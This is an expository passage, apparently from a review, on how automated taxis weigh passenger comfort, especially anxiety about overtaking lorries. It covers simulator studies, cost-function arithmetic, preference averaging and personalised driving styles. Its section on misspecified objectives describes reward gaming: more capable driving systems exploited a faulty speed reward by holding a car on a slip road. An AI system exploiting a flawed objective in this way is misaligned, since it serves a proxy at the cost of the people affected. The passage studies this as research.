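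Passengers can feel safe but physically uncomfortable, or the reverse. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, interviewed people after a ride and found psychological comfort alongside physical discomfort. During the overtake, the passenger in the taxi is physically comfortable because the movement is gentle, but they are terrified.

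The word "comfort" often covers both, and researchers have no agreed definition of it for automated driving. A participant who rates a ride 3 out of 10 for comfort could be nauseous or frightened, and researchers can't tell which from the rating alone.

### Why being driven can be worse than driving

Peng, Öztürk and colleagues link concerns about passengers' comfort to the loss of control and of the ability to predict what the vehicle will do next. A driver overtaking a lorry chooses when to pull out and can still drop back if it feels wrong. The taxi's passenger finds out about the lane change from the indicator or the first sideways movement, and can't call it off.

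People seem to tolerate less as passengers than as drivers. Haselberger and colleagues cite earlier findings that people prefer lower speeds when someone or something else is driving, and find the movements of an automated car more demanding than those of a car they drive themselves.

Passengers may also feel less comfortable when they cannot see what is coming. Su and Jia (2024), in *Study and Analysis of Human Discomfort in Autonomous Vehicles*, took 20 people aged 22 to 38 through 27 recorded journeys in a moving simulator. Participants pressed a button harder the more uncomfortable they felt. Twelve reacted differently to left and right lane changes, and 11 of those 12 found moving right worse. The simulated seat was on the left side of the car, with a poorer view of traffic on the right. Su and Jia suggest that participants were less sure whether a move to the right was safe. A passenger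 in the back of a taxi usually sees less of the road than someone in front, and a lorry ahead blocks most of the remaining view.

Knowing the reason for a manoeuvre can make it easier to accept. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues describe experiments by Carlowitz and colleagues (2024) on braking at crossings and junctions. Passengers generally preferred gentle braking, but they accepted harder braking when they understood that the car was yielding to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly. But the reason doesn't always reassure people. Su and Jia's participants pressed the button harder when the car stopped correctly for pedestrians, possibly because it reacted later than they wanted.

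For some anxious people, however, being driven may be a relief. *Determining how individuals manage their driving anxiety* lists fear of being judged by others among the causes that people give, and Massey University mentions fear of other drivers' road rage. Passengers don't have to worry about others judging their driving. A taxi ride may relax someone who fears making a mistake at the wheel but be unbearable for someone who copes by keeping control, though both would count as anxious drivers in the New Zealand surveys.

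### Which driving styles passengers prefer

A driving style is the way a driver or system habitually drives, including speed, following distance, braking and readiness to overtake. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) tested whether people prefer an automated car that drives as they do. The study used a moving simulator at the University of Leeds and included 24 drivers aged 20 to 49.

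The simulator drove each participant along five miles of country and village roads in three styles. Two styles replayed real people's driving. The "Defensive" driver had scored low on a questionnaire about sensation seeking (a taste for intense and risky experiences), and the "Aggressive" driver had scored high and drove faster. The third style, "Turner", came from a neural network that the researchers had trained on ten other people's driving. Participants rode with each style twice, rating its comfort on one ride and its naturalness on the other. The researchers defined naturalness as closeness to the participant's own driving. At 24 points on each drive, a beep prompted participants to give a rating from −5 to +5.

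Participants rated Defensive the most comfortable. The odds of a higher comfort rating were 4.0 times as great for Defensive as for Aggressive, and 7.2 times as great as for Turner. These are ratios of odds, so they don't mean that the ride felt four or seven times as comfortable. Participants rated Aggressive slightly more comfortable than Turner at the beeps, with an odds ratio of 1.8, but their overall ratings after each drive showed no significant difference between those two.

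Turner's poor result is weak evidence about learned driving in general. Peng, Merat and colleagues acknowledge that they trained it on data from few people and used simple, hand-tuned controllers to carry out its plans.

The 11 participants who scored high on sensation seeking rated the Aggressive driving style about as natural as the Defensive one, but found Defensive much more comfortable. They apparently recognised something like their own driving in the Aggressive style but did not enjoy it as passengers, which complicates the idea that people want a car to drive like them.

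Peng, Merat and colleagues report that in a simulator experiment by Hartwich and colleagues (2018), drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred a replay of their own driving, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster, unfamiliar style. Perhaps the older drivers drove slowly to allow for their own reaction times and saw no need for an automated car to do the same. Whatever the reason, a developer who gave every older passenger the slowest setting would have displeased many of them.

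Haselberger and colleagues secretly recorded how their participants drove and later replayed the recordings as one of four automated styles. The other three were "passive", which cornered gently and moved slightly away from oncoming traffic, "rail", which kept to the centre of the lane, and "sportive", which cut corners and accelerated harder. The 32 people who completed the study rode along a rural road with more than 30 bends, in clear weather and in rain. After each ride they rated how relaxed they had been, with 10 the best score. Passive averaged 8.6, rail 7.8, the replay of their own driving 7.1 and sportive 5.6.

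Only 18% of participants clearly recognised the replay of their own driving. Haselberger and colleagues think this supports an earlier suggestion that people want an automated car to drive the way they believe they drive. If so, copying how a passenger actually drives would give them a style they neither recognise nor especially like.

Researchers have mostly studied passengers' anxiety and comfort in simulators, which pose no physical danger. *Passenger Response to Driving Style in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Dillen, 2019) used a real automated vehicle at the University of Waterloo. Twenty passengers rode through four kinds of event with varying features, such as acceleration and the distance to a vehicle ahead. The study recorded their ratings and bodily signs such as skin response. Passengers reacted more strongly to events that involved a stop. A vehicle ahead, especially a close one, also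 changed how strongly they reacted to the other features, so acceleration that is tolerable on an empty road may be unpleasant behind a lorry.

Peng, Öztürk and colleagues took 27 people over 60 on a 20-minute ride through Delft, about a quarter of it on a motorway with a limit of 100 km/h. A human drove the van from behind a screen, but the passengers, who saw the road on displays, believed that it was driving itself. Researchers call this method Wizard of Oz. From the interviews, the researchers concluded that automated vehicles should drive smoothly and cautiously, and react early to unexpected events. However, the hidden drivers had instructions to brake gently and keep large distances, so the passengers had no brisk ride to compare with this one.

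This evidence is recent and comes from a public road, but the vehicle was not a robotaxi. Dillen's vehicle did drive itself, but her passengers were taking part in an experiment. Neither study covers someone alone in a driverless taxi who needs to reach an appointment.

### Drivers who interrupt a safe overtake

A Japanese experiment comes closest to the lorry example because it concerns overtaking. In *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) studied why drivers take over when the system hasn't prompted them to. They tested 23 researchers from the Japan Automobile Research Institute in a simulator with a Level 3 system, which needs a person ready to take control.

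The car travelled at 40 km/h along a residential street with one lane in each direction until it reached a stopped vehicle in its lane. If the oncoming lane was clear for about 400 metres, the car slowed and passed without stopping. If oncoming cars were too near, it stopped, waited for a large enough gap and then passed. Each participant experienced 12 versions of this scenario, which differed in the position of the stopped vehicle, the oncoming traffic and whether another car was in front. The system could handle all 12 without help, but the researchers told participants only that it would never prompt them for help and that they could intervene if they felt unsafe or disagreed with its driving.

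Participants took control in 57 of the 276 overtakes, about one in five. They wanted to take control in another 108 but didn't. When asked whether the manoeuvre had been safe, they called it unsafe 48 times and slightly unsafe 30 times.

More than half of the interventions came while the car was still approaching the stopped vehicle. Some participants thought the car had come too close, while others thought it had left too much room. Of the 57 interventions, 34 occurred when an oncoming car was still about 266 metres away. The system classified that gap as too short for its normal slow pass, so it stopped and waited. Participants said they worried that the system had not detected the distant car.

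Muslim and colleagues conclude that the drivers took over because the car's behaviour felt unsafe to them, not because they wanted to do something riskier. Many of the comments fit this explanation, but perhaps not all. Other participants complained that the car was slow, and those who took over generally moved sideways faster than the system did. Some of the 57 may have been impatient and seen a gap they would normally have used.

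The participants were experts on automated driving, so unfamiliarity with the technology can't easily explain their unease. Their average trust rating for automated vehicles also rose during the experiment, from 3.69 to 4.56. Evidently, a person can come to trust automated vehicles more in general and still want to stop one during a particular manoeuvre.

The 108 overtakes that participants wanted to interrupt but did not are the most relevant to the taxi. A Level 3 driver has pedals and a steering wheel, so the vehicle's records show when they intervene. If they only want to intervene, the records show a normal overtake. The taxi passenger has nothing to intervene with, so all of their objections go unrecorded in the same way.

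### Differences between people and between situations

Staying behind the lorry is not the more comfortable choice for many passengers, although the example has so far assumed that it is. In Su and Jia's experiment, 18 of the 20 participants were significantly more uncomfortable when the car closely followed another vehicle than when the road ahead was open. On highways, the average discomfort score was higher for close following (0.28) than for changing lanes to the right (0.20) or left (0.13). Participants also reported mild but persistent discomfort when the car cruised at 55 miles per hour on a highway, apparently because they found it too slow.

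A typical passenger might therefore prefer the taxi to overtake the lorry, while the anxious one would prefer it to drop back. Dropping back leaves a longer gap than following closely, which might avoid much of the discomfort that Su and Jia measured. But it would also make the trip longer, with no benefit to a passenger who is not afraid of lorries.

The same person's reactions also change with the road and the weather. Rain made participants in Haselberger and colleagues' study less relaxed with both the passive and the sportive styles. In Peng, Merat and colleagues' study, the odds ratio in favour of Defensive over Turner was about 5 on straight rural roads and about 17 on some bends.

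Haselberger and colleagues also had the car meet four oncoming lorries on each drive. The lorries made participants significantly less relaxed with every driving style except passive, which moved the car about 20 centimetres away from each one. This small movement may have helped, even though only 15% of participants clearly noticed the car reacting to oncoming traffic. It can't be the whole explanation, because the passive style was also gentler in other ways. The result is still encouraging for designing cars for people who dislike lorries, but overtaking a lorry takes longer than meeting one, and the study did not specifically recruit people who feared lorries.

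### How few of the participants had driving anxiety

None of these researchers set out to study people with driving anxiety. The studies of automated rides described above had 178 participants in total, excluding the experiments by Hartwich and colleagues and by Carlowitz and colleagues. If those participants resembled the general population, then by Becker and colleagues' estimate about two would have had a driving phobia at some point in their lives, and by the New Zealand figures between 11 and 28 would have had moderate or worse driving anxiety. The true numbers may well be lower, because people who avoid cars are unlikely to volunteer for two hours in a simulator.

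Haselberger and colleagues came closest to measuring driving anxiety, using a questionnaire about driving habits that includes a score for anxious driving. Participants with higher scores were less relaxed during the rides, trusted the system less and thought it more likely to fail. The correlations were small, between 0.11 and 0.28 in size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The questionnaire covers how people behave at the wheel. It does not cover fear of being driven, and its score is not a diagnosis. The correlations also don't show whether anxious people want a different driving style from everyone else or just feel worse with every style.

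Some of the methods also make severe distress hard to detect. Su and Jia rescaled each participant's button presses against that person's own average. This is reasonable for comparing manoeuvres, since people press with different force, but it means a terrified participant and a slightly uneasy one can produce the same scores.

People prefer gentle driving consistently enough to justify making it the default, but a gentle default may not be enough for an anxious passenger. In most of these experiments, the driving styles differed in how hard the car accelerated, braked or cornered. The taxi's overtake was already smooth by those measures, but the passenger was afraid of the lorry and the motorway. None of these studies had participants with that fear compare a gentle overtake with a longer journey behind the lorry.

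## Why a car can meet its objective and still fail its passenger

Overtaking the lorry gently and following it at a distance can both be safe and legal, so something other than safety and law has to settle which one the taxi does. The argument that the taxi can choose correctly by its own measure and wrongly by its passenger's has four premises:

1. Safety and the law leave the car several acceptable manoeuvres.
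2. The cost function picks among them.
3. The developers set its weights for a whole fleet.
4. This passenger would weigh the same things differently.

If all four are true, the manoeuvre with the lowest score may not be the one this passenger would choose. It still could be, because two people with different weights can want the same manoeuvre.

### The lorry in numbers

Suppose the cost function has only two terms:

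$$J = a \times \text{minutes lost} + b \times \text{seconds beside the lorry}$$

The numbers here are invented. Overtaking loses no time but puts the passenger beside the lorry for 8 seconds. Staying behind loses 4 minutes but avoids that. The weight $a$ is 1.

| Manoeuvre | Minutes lost | Seconds beside the lorry | Score with b = 0.1 | Score with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 8 |
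| Stay behind | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The car chooses the option with the lower score, so it overtakes if $b$ is 0.1 and should stay behind if $b$ is 1. The choice changes at $b = 0.5$, where $8b = 4$.

Because $a$ is 1, $b$ is the delay, in minutes, that a passenger would accept to avoid one second beside the lorry. A $b$ of 0.1 means six seconds of delay, 0.5 means thirty seconds, and 1 means a minute. A passenger with a $b$ of 0.4 would accept four times as much delay as one with a $b$ of 0.1, but both want to overtake. If the fleet's weight is 0.1, the car overtakes, which fails only the passengers whose $b$ is above 0.5.

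The flip point also depends on the situation. If staying behind added 12 minutes to the trip, the flip point would move to 1.5, and even the passenger with a $b$ of 1 would prefer to overtake.

### Testing the premises

Simulation gives some support to the claim that safety leaves room for choice. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a car on a three-lane highway with 18 other vehicles. They fixed the weight on collision risk and let the planner learn separate weights on speed, acceleration and motion sickness for each of three simulated passengers. The resulting driving styles were distinctly different, and no run with the complete method ended in a collision.

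Those passengers were simulated with formulas, though, and each run lasted a minute at most. A separate safety check also overrode the planner in about 1.6% of the frames recorded during learning, and the passenger's weights had no effect in those moments. They also have no effect when a pedestrian steps into the road and hard braking is the only safe option. The premise is therefore true of much ordinary driving but not of every moment, and it requires only that the remaining options be safe enough, not equally safe.

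The premise about the cost function holds only for planners that have one, but the argument applies equally to learned systems. A single score also loses information. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises researchers for adding several objectives into one number, which obscures trade-offs that real deployments must handle separately. An engineer who sees only that overtaking scored 0.8 and staying behind scored 4 can't tell that the whole 0.8 came from time beside a lorry.

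The premise about the fleet is worded too strongly. According to *Drive My Way* (2026), existing systems typically offer a few preset modes, such as "sport", "comfort" and "eco", or some manual adjustment. A car with three modes may have three sets of weights, but that helps the anxious passenger only if one of them puts $b$ above 0.5.

A car's objective may also not be based on any measurement of what the fleet's passengers want. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on driving systems trained by reinforcement learning. For eight of them, the researchers described how they had arrived at their reward functions, and in all eight cases they had tuned the weights or changed the terms by trial and error until the system drove satisfactorily. Companies may do better, but weights chosen this way reflect what the engineers found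 satisfactory, which may not match what even the average passenger wants.

Of the four, the claim that passengers differ is the best supported, because people in the comfort studies rated the same rides so differently. But those studies didn't measure how many minutes a person would give up for comfort, so a developer can't use them to work out how many riders are above a flip point like 0.5.

### Omission

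If the developers leave "seconds beside the lorry" out of the formula, overtaking scores 0, staying behind scores $4a$, and the car overtakes at every positive value of $a$. Even with a slider for each remaining weight, the passenger could not express their fear.

With more terms in the formula, a slider might give the right result by accident. Suppose each lane change carries a small penalty for jerk. A large enough weight on jerk would then keep the taxi behind the lorry, but it would also keep the taxi behind a slow caravan, which this passenger doesn't mind passing. The weight would have no effect when a lorry drives level with the taxi in the next lane for two minutes, because that involves no jerk.

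Knox and colleagues write that leaving an attribute out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it, a phrase from an earlier paper by Amodei and colleagues. In the lorry formula, omission has the same effect as setting $b$ to zero. In Knox and colleagues' example, a car whose reward has a term for progress but none for passenger experience may accelerate and brake hard.

Such gaps are common in research systems. Nine publications in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues have no comfort term, and only one treats the distance to the vehicle ahead as a matter of comfort. Personalising the weights doesn't add the missing terms. Mo and colleagues learn a separate set of weights for each passenger, but only for speed, acceleration and motion sickness, so no weight would reflect a passenger's fear of lorries.

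One reason a car's objective may omit fear is that fear is hard to measure. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, note that an objective such as "minimize passenger discomfort" is typically not directly measurable, so the designer needs a measurable stand-in. If the car can't observe the stand-in during training, they suggest using one of its causes instead. Time spent beside a lorry is one such cause, and the perception software already tracks where the lorry is. But the designer has to think of including it, as well as tunnels, high bridges and cars that follow too closely. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, suggest that users' reactions could point to objectives missing from a system's model, but this would reveal the omission only after someone had a bad ride.

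Omitted terms can also cause plainly bad driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that networks that learned by driving in simulation among copies of themselves did not consistently yield at crosswalks. One proposed remedy is a penalty for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Anyone who watched those cars would notice the fault, but a missing term for lorries is much easier to overlook because most test riders would have no complaint.

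A formula can also include the right term but give it the wrong mathematical form. Multiplying $b$ by the number of seconds counts every second equally, but a passenger might bear five seconds and panic in the sixth. Mo and colleagues built one of their simulated passengers, Zoey, to test a similar threshold. Her emotion score stays between 0 and 1 until her motion sickness reaches 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and then it drops to −1,000 or below. The learned weights improved the average emotion score in seven of their nine scenarios, but Mo and colleagues report limitations with threshold preferences like Zoey's.

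### Averaging

With the term back in the objective, a company that knows what every passenger wants might find that 90 of 100 passengers have a $b$ of 0.1 and 10 have a $b$ of 1. The mean is 0.19. If the car uses that mean as its weight, overtaking has the lower score (1.52, against 4 for staying behind), so the car overtakes for all 100 passengers.

| Policy | Cost to the 90 | Cost to the 10 | Total |
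|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake with everyone | 72 | 80 | 152 |
| Stay behind with everyone | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Give each passenger their own choice | 72 | 40 | 112 |

The averaging is correct, and overtaking is a much better policy if the car must treat all 100 passengers alike. But treating them alike causes an avoidable loss of 40, which falls entirely on the ten anxious passengers.

The result can be harsher if a company learns from people's choices instead of their weights. Developers of language models often show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit one scoring model to everyone's replies. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people's choices depend on something missing from the model's input, the standard version of this method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how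 often it beats the others. With only two options, this amounts to a majority vote.

Suppose the ten anxious passengers have a $b$ of 5. The mean rises to 0.59, and a car that used the mean would stay behind the lorry. But if the company asks all 100 passengers to pick between the two manoeuvres, 90 still pick overtaking. The car overtakes because each passenger gets one vote, however strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training removes the information. This helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who badly needed it.

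Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single model this process produces as the preferences of a "mythical" user. They ask how much worse off real users are, on average, than they could be. They show that if each person makes only one comparison, every method falls short for some populations, because comparisons reveal too little about how strongly people feel. They study language models, but a fleet that learned from answers to "Did you like that overtake?" would have the same problem.

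The totals in the table are based on the assumption that one person's costs can be added to another's. Gölz and colleagues make the same assumption when they score every user's satisfaction between 0 and 1 and take the mean. The lorry example measures everything in minutes of delay, so a minute counts the same for a retired person on an outing as for a nurse late for a shift. A different scale can reverse a result. When the ten have a $b$ of 5, staying behind with everyone has the lower total in minutes, at 400 against 472. If each person's worse option instead counts as 1 and their better option as 0, overtaking has the lower total, at 10 against 90.

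Letting each passenger choose avoids most of this problem. Each of the 100 gets the manoeuvre they prefer, so nobody has to weigh the fear of ten passengers against the impatience of the other ninety.

### Context-blindness

A personal weight can also fail, because the same person's $b$ changes. If $b$ is 0.3 on a dry afternoon and 0.8 on a wet night, overtaking scores 2.4 in the dry, when the passenger would rather overtake, and 6.4 in the wet, when they would rather wait. If four trips in five are dry, their average $b$ is 0.4, and a car that stores the average overtakes every time. The arithmetic is the same as for the 100 passengers, but with one person's trips instead of different people.

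Harland and colleagues argue that, for AI systems in general, what one person needs can't be fixed across all contexts, and that a system that settles on one solution may become outdated as preferences change. Knox and colleagues note that the weight given to each party's interests can differ between contexts, even for the same car. They suggest using either several reward functions or a single one that takes the context as an input. Abouelazm and colleagues, however, found no publication that had adapted its reward function to context, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still describes most rewards in the literature as sums that discard context.

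A passenger's preferences can change with rain and darkness, which are easier for the car to account for because it already senses both. They can also change with the passenger's mood, but a camera facing the road can't detect that the passenger may have slept badly or just had an argument. Passengers also give more weight to time when they have a train to catch. Mo and colleagues assume that a passenger's preferences stay the same throughout each learning experiment, and say that changing preferences would need a different model.

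### Misspecified objectives

AI safety researchers have studied faulty objectives for years as "reward misspecification". In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained systems on them, and scored the resulting behaviour with the true reward. Five of the nine made the true result worse. In the traffic task, setting the penalty for lane changes too low did harm, but setting the penalty for acceleration too low did not. A wrong weight can be harmless there for the same reason that a $b$ of 0.1 serves a passenger whose own $b$ is 0.4.

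Another of their rewards measured average speed instead of average commuting time. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones held it on the slip road indefinitely, which kept the average speed high because the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. In general, the more capable systems scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one.

Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three kinds. In misweighting, the reward has the right terms but gives them the wrong relative importance, as the fleet average does for the ten anxious passengers. In an ontological fault, the reward uses the wrong quantity to represent a concept, such as speed for commuting time. Pan and colleagues also count a reward that ignores political cost as ontological, so omission belongs in this category. In a scope fault, the reward measures the right thing over too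 narrow a range. Context-blindness resembles a scope fault if the company learned a passenger's weights only on dry days.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a theoretical model in which a robot's objective covers only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. All the attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could reduce it further to improve an attribute its objective includes.

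The theory also includes a proof of when the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. For any level of well-being, the achievable states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, and the attribute omitted from the objective must be able to fall far enough. One overtake does far less harm than that, because it lasts 8 seconds and a planner that rewards progress gains nothing by prolonging it. The theory is more relevant to what happens as planners improve. If developers train a car to find every usable gap in traffic, it will pass more lorries, and the anxious passenger's rides will get worse with each release.

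None of this work deals with disagreement like that over the lorry. Pan and colleagues compare each faulty reward with a single true one, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has only one person to satisfy. Knox and colleagues recommend testing a reward function on two drives that people agree about, such as one that crashes halfway and one where the car never leaves its parking space. Of the nine functions they could test this way, seven scored the crash higher. The method catches serious errors, but only where people agree on which drive is better. They don't agree about whether to pass the lorry, so a reward function could pass every test of this kind and still be wrong for one passenger in ten.

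Knox and colleagues also object to the term "reward hacking" because it blames a system for correctly optimising a flawed function. The same objection applies to blaming the taxi.

### Unstable and mistaken preferences

A developer might reply that there is no reliable $b$ to find. People ask for one thing before a ride and want another during it, and they misjudge what they would enjoy.

Some instability doesn't matter. If the passenger's $b$ varies between 0.8 and 1.2, they want to stay behind this lorry every time. But if it varies between 0.2 and 0.8, the developer has a point, and no stored number will be right for long. It can also be hard to tell whether a preference is unstable or depends on context. A passenger who wants to overtake on Monday but not on Thursday may be inconsistent, or may be responding to rain on Thursday. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat noisy choices and unrecorded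 circumstances as two forms of the same problem, which they call hidden context. Their method estimates a spread of possible values for each option instead of one value, so developers can treat a wide spread as a sign that something is missing.

How the company asks also matters. Hardly anyone could say what a second beside a lorry is worth in minutes. Knox and colleagues observe that people struggle to score drives consistently but can sometimes easily say which of two is better. For this lorry, one such comparison is enough, because it shows whether $b$ is above or below 0.5.

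Shi and Knox build a procedure from questions like that, in which every answer rules out part of the remaining range of weights. They count it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict, since the procedure never repeats a question. This is a weakness when a passenger wavers, because the procedure would rely on Monday's answer even if the passenger would answer differently on Thursday.

The passenger may believe that overtaking lorries is far more dangerous than it is. This doesn't damage the argument, because $b$ stands for how bad the seconds beside the lorry feel, and they feel just as bad if the belief is false. A more serious problem for the argument is that the passenger may be wrong about their own feelings. If they find four minutes of staring at the back of a lorry worse than eight seconds beside it, a car that obeys their request makes the ride worse.

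Watching what people do may not work better than asking them what they want. The simulator studies suggested that people may not like a car that copies how they drive. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) proposes learning from when drivers intervene instead, but the taxi's passenger can't intervene.

Even if all these doubts are justified, they aren't a reason to prefer the fleet's weights, which also came from the preferences of either the engineers who did the tuning or the drivers in the recordings. A company that distrusts its passengers' answers must still put some value on a second beside the lorry, and leaving the term out sets that value to zero. Harland and colleagues argue that no system can know a new user's preferences perfectly before the first interaction, so some mismatch is unavoidable. That is a reason to treat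 the first setting as a guess.

Passengers might also lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that people whose answers shape a shared model can have an incentive to misreport. Suppose the ten anxious passengers, whose real $b$ is 1, all claim it is 5. The fleet's mean rises to 0.59, and every taxi stays behind every such lorry. Together, the ten save 40 and the other ninety lose 288. If each passenger had their own weight, the ten would already have the ride they wanted, and exaggerating would gain them nothing here.

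## Writing passenger preferences into the driving system

A passenger who would accept a minute's delay to avoid each second beside a lorry needs a way to communicate that preference to the car. The simplest is to choose a driving style from a short menu. Developers can also let the passenger set several weights, infer the weights from the passenger's reactions, or use a language model to turn what the passenger says into an instruction for the planner. In the most detailed proposal, developers specify which goals come first in which circumstances, and when the car should ask the passenger. Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from simulated driving, and some of it also relies on simulated passengers.

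### Preset styles

By late 2025, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software offered five speed profiles, called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. They affect lane choice as well as speed. Mad Max changes lanes more often than Hurry, and Sloth picks lanes more conservatively than Chill, so the profile affects whether the car passes a lorry. But this is a Level 2 system, so the person who chooses the profile is a driver who can cancel a lane change.

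Waymo's riders can't cancel one, and at that time they had no such menu. In November 2025 a Waymo product manager told The Wall Street Journal that the company had been making its cars more assertive, a change that applied to all riders at once. There are good reasons for it, since a hesitant car holds up traffic and Waymo's driving errors have mostly come from too much caution. But if assertive driving includes passing slow vehicles sooner, rides got worse for the anxious passenger, who had no setting to prevent it.

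Neither company publishes what a preset changes inside its planner. In a planner with a cost function, a preset would probably load a different set of weights, target speeds and limits, so one choice would change them all together. No preset suits a passenger who likes to travel fast but can't bear being alongside lorries. Sloth might keep them behind the lorry, but it would also drive slowly on an empty road.

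Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) tried to define presets more carefully in *StyleDrive*, which sorts nearly 30,000 recorded driving scenes from Singapore and the United States into aggressive, normal and conservative. They labelled each scene twice, once with rules about speed, acceleration and distance to other vehicles, and once with an AI model that analysed the video. A scene counted as aggressive if either method labelled it that way, but as conservative only if both did. All other scenes counted as normal, and people reviewed the borderline cases.

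Judging by the labels, style seems to matter more in lane changes than in ordinary lane-following. Drivers were labelled aggressive in 32.4% of lane changes and conservative in 12.7%, compared with 10.8% and 4.1% when they followed their lane. The labelling rule inflates the aggressive share and shrinks the conservative one in both kinds of scene, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

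Hao and colleagues also criticise how researchers score comfort. The scoring method they started from, used in the NavSim simulator, penalises a drive when acceleration or jerk exceeds a threshold that is the same for everyone, although a manoeuvre that feels abrupt to a cautious person may be fine for someone else. The method treats time to collision even more crudely, failing a planned path if the software detects a possible collision, whether 0.1 or 1.4 seconds away.

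Their replacement uses different thresholds for each style:

| Style | Limits on acceleration and jerk | Shortest acceptable time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 20% tighter | 1.2 seconds |
| Normal | Unchanged | 1.0 second |
| Aggressive | 20% looser | 0.8 seconds |

A lane change that reaches 90% of the normal jerk limit therefore passes as normal or aggressive but fails as conservative.

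The new score also changes how progress counts. The old one gave full marks to any car that went at least as far as a rule-based reference driver. The new one compares the car with the human who drove the same scene, over four seconds, and penalises it for going too far as well as not far enough:

$$S = \max\left(1 - 1.2\left(\frac{d_{car}-d_{human}}{R}\right)^2,\ 0\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance covered and $R$ is a tolerance that grows with the human's distance. If the human covered 30 metres, $R$ is 6, so a car that covers 33 metres scores 0.7 and one that covers 36 scores 0. The rule therefore penalises a car for going farther than a cautious driver did.

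Hao and colleagues then gave four existing driving models the style label as an extra input. Three scored higher, with the best rising from 79.33 to 84.10 out of 100. The fourth, which has no perception of its surroundings, got worse.

Most of this improvement seems to come from training with the labels, and very little from matching the style to the scene, so it is not strong evidence for presets. When the researchers gave the best model the same label in every scene, it scored 83.90 with the conservative label, 83.52 with the normal label and 83.04 with the aggressive label. Giving it the correct label for each scene added only 0.2 points over always using the conservative label. This is partly because most of the score doesn't penalise a car for being too safe or too smooth.

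All of this took place in simulation, where the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and didn't react to the car. No passengers rated the driving, and the researchers chose the 20% adjustments themselves. The labels describe how people drove, which isn't a reliable guide to how they want to be driven. A car that applied the table's aggressive row to the Leeds study's sensation seekers would probably be too rough for them, since they were more comfortable with defensive driving.

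Tighter thresholds don't help the passenger who fears lorries either. The taxi's overtake was gentle and kept safe gaps, so it could meet even the conservative limits. Hao and colleagues tried using more than three driving styles, but found that the finer categories were often ambiguous or overlapped. Even if they were distinct, more presets would only add steps between cautious and aggressive, which wouldn't account for a fear of lorries.

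### Weights that the passenger sets

With separate weights, a passenger can in principle ask for a smooth ride without also asking for a slow one. But developers normally fix these weights when they train a learned driving system. If the passenger wants different ones, the developers must train the system again or keep a separate network for every combination of weights.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids this. Instead of a single reward, the system receives a list of numbers, one for each objective, and learns how to drive for many different ways of weighing them. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, applied the method to a car that steers from camera images. At each moment, their system receives

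$$r = (r_{core},\ r_{aggressiveness},\ r_{comfort},\ r_{speed},\ r_{efficiency}).$$

The core reward covers what every passenger needs, and the passenger can't change it. It encourages the car to follow its route and brake for hazards, and penalises collisions, leaving the road or lane, and speeding. The other four rewards describe driving style. The aggressiveness reward favours hard acceleration and sharp turning, the comfort reward penalises jerk and abrupt changes in steering or speed, the speed reward favours staying close to a target based on the speed limit, and the efficiency reward favours steady driving with little throttle.

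The passenger supplies four weights between 0 and 1. They work like the weights in the lorry formula, except that the car maximizes the total instead of minimizing it.

Training a single network to handle every combination of weights takes four steps:

1. At the start of each practice drive, the software picks random style weights that add up to 1 and feeds them to the network along with the camera image, the car's speed and the next point on the route.
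2. A second network, called the critic, estimates how much of each reward the car can expect from an action. It keeps the five estimates separate.
3. The software multiplies the estimates by the weights and adjusts the driving network towards actions with a better weighted result. It also penalises the critic when its estimates point in a different direction from the weights.
4. It replays stored experience with other weights attached, so that one drive teaches the network about several kinds of passenger.

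After training, the weights are another input, like the speed limit, so a passenger could change them halfway through a ride and the driving would change without retraining.

Surmann and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. On a right turn at a T-junction, the car's sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 metres per second squared with all the weight on aggressiveness and at 0.9 with all the weight on comfort. Across 480 simulated drives, more weight on speed made the car faster, and more weight on comfort reduced jerk.

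The car drove badly. On test routes of only 300 to 800 metres, it completed 57% of the distance on average, and it sometimes hit other vehicles or objects. It also ignored traffic lights, which the researchers had left out of the task. They describe its driving as robust, which is hard to accept for a taxi. They did show that one network can follow a changing set of weights, and that ability may carry over to a system that drives better. The core reward does not forbid collisions the way a hard constraint would, so a commercial version would also need a separate safety check.

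More weight on comfort also made the car slower. The weights share a fixed total, so raising the weight on comfort leaves less for the other goals, and jerk is easier to avoid at low speeds. Passengers who wanted a smooth ride at normal speed might have to search for a combination of weights that provides both. The study had no passengers, so it didn't test whether they could find one, and they may not understand what a slider marked "efficiency" would change.

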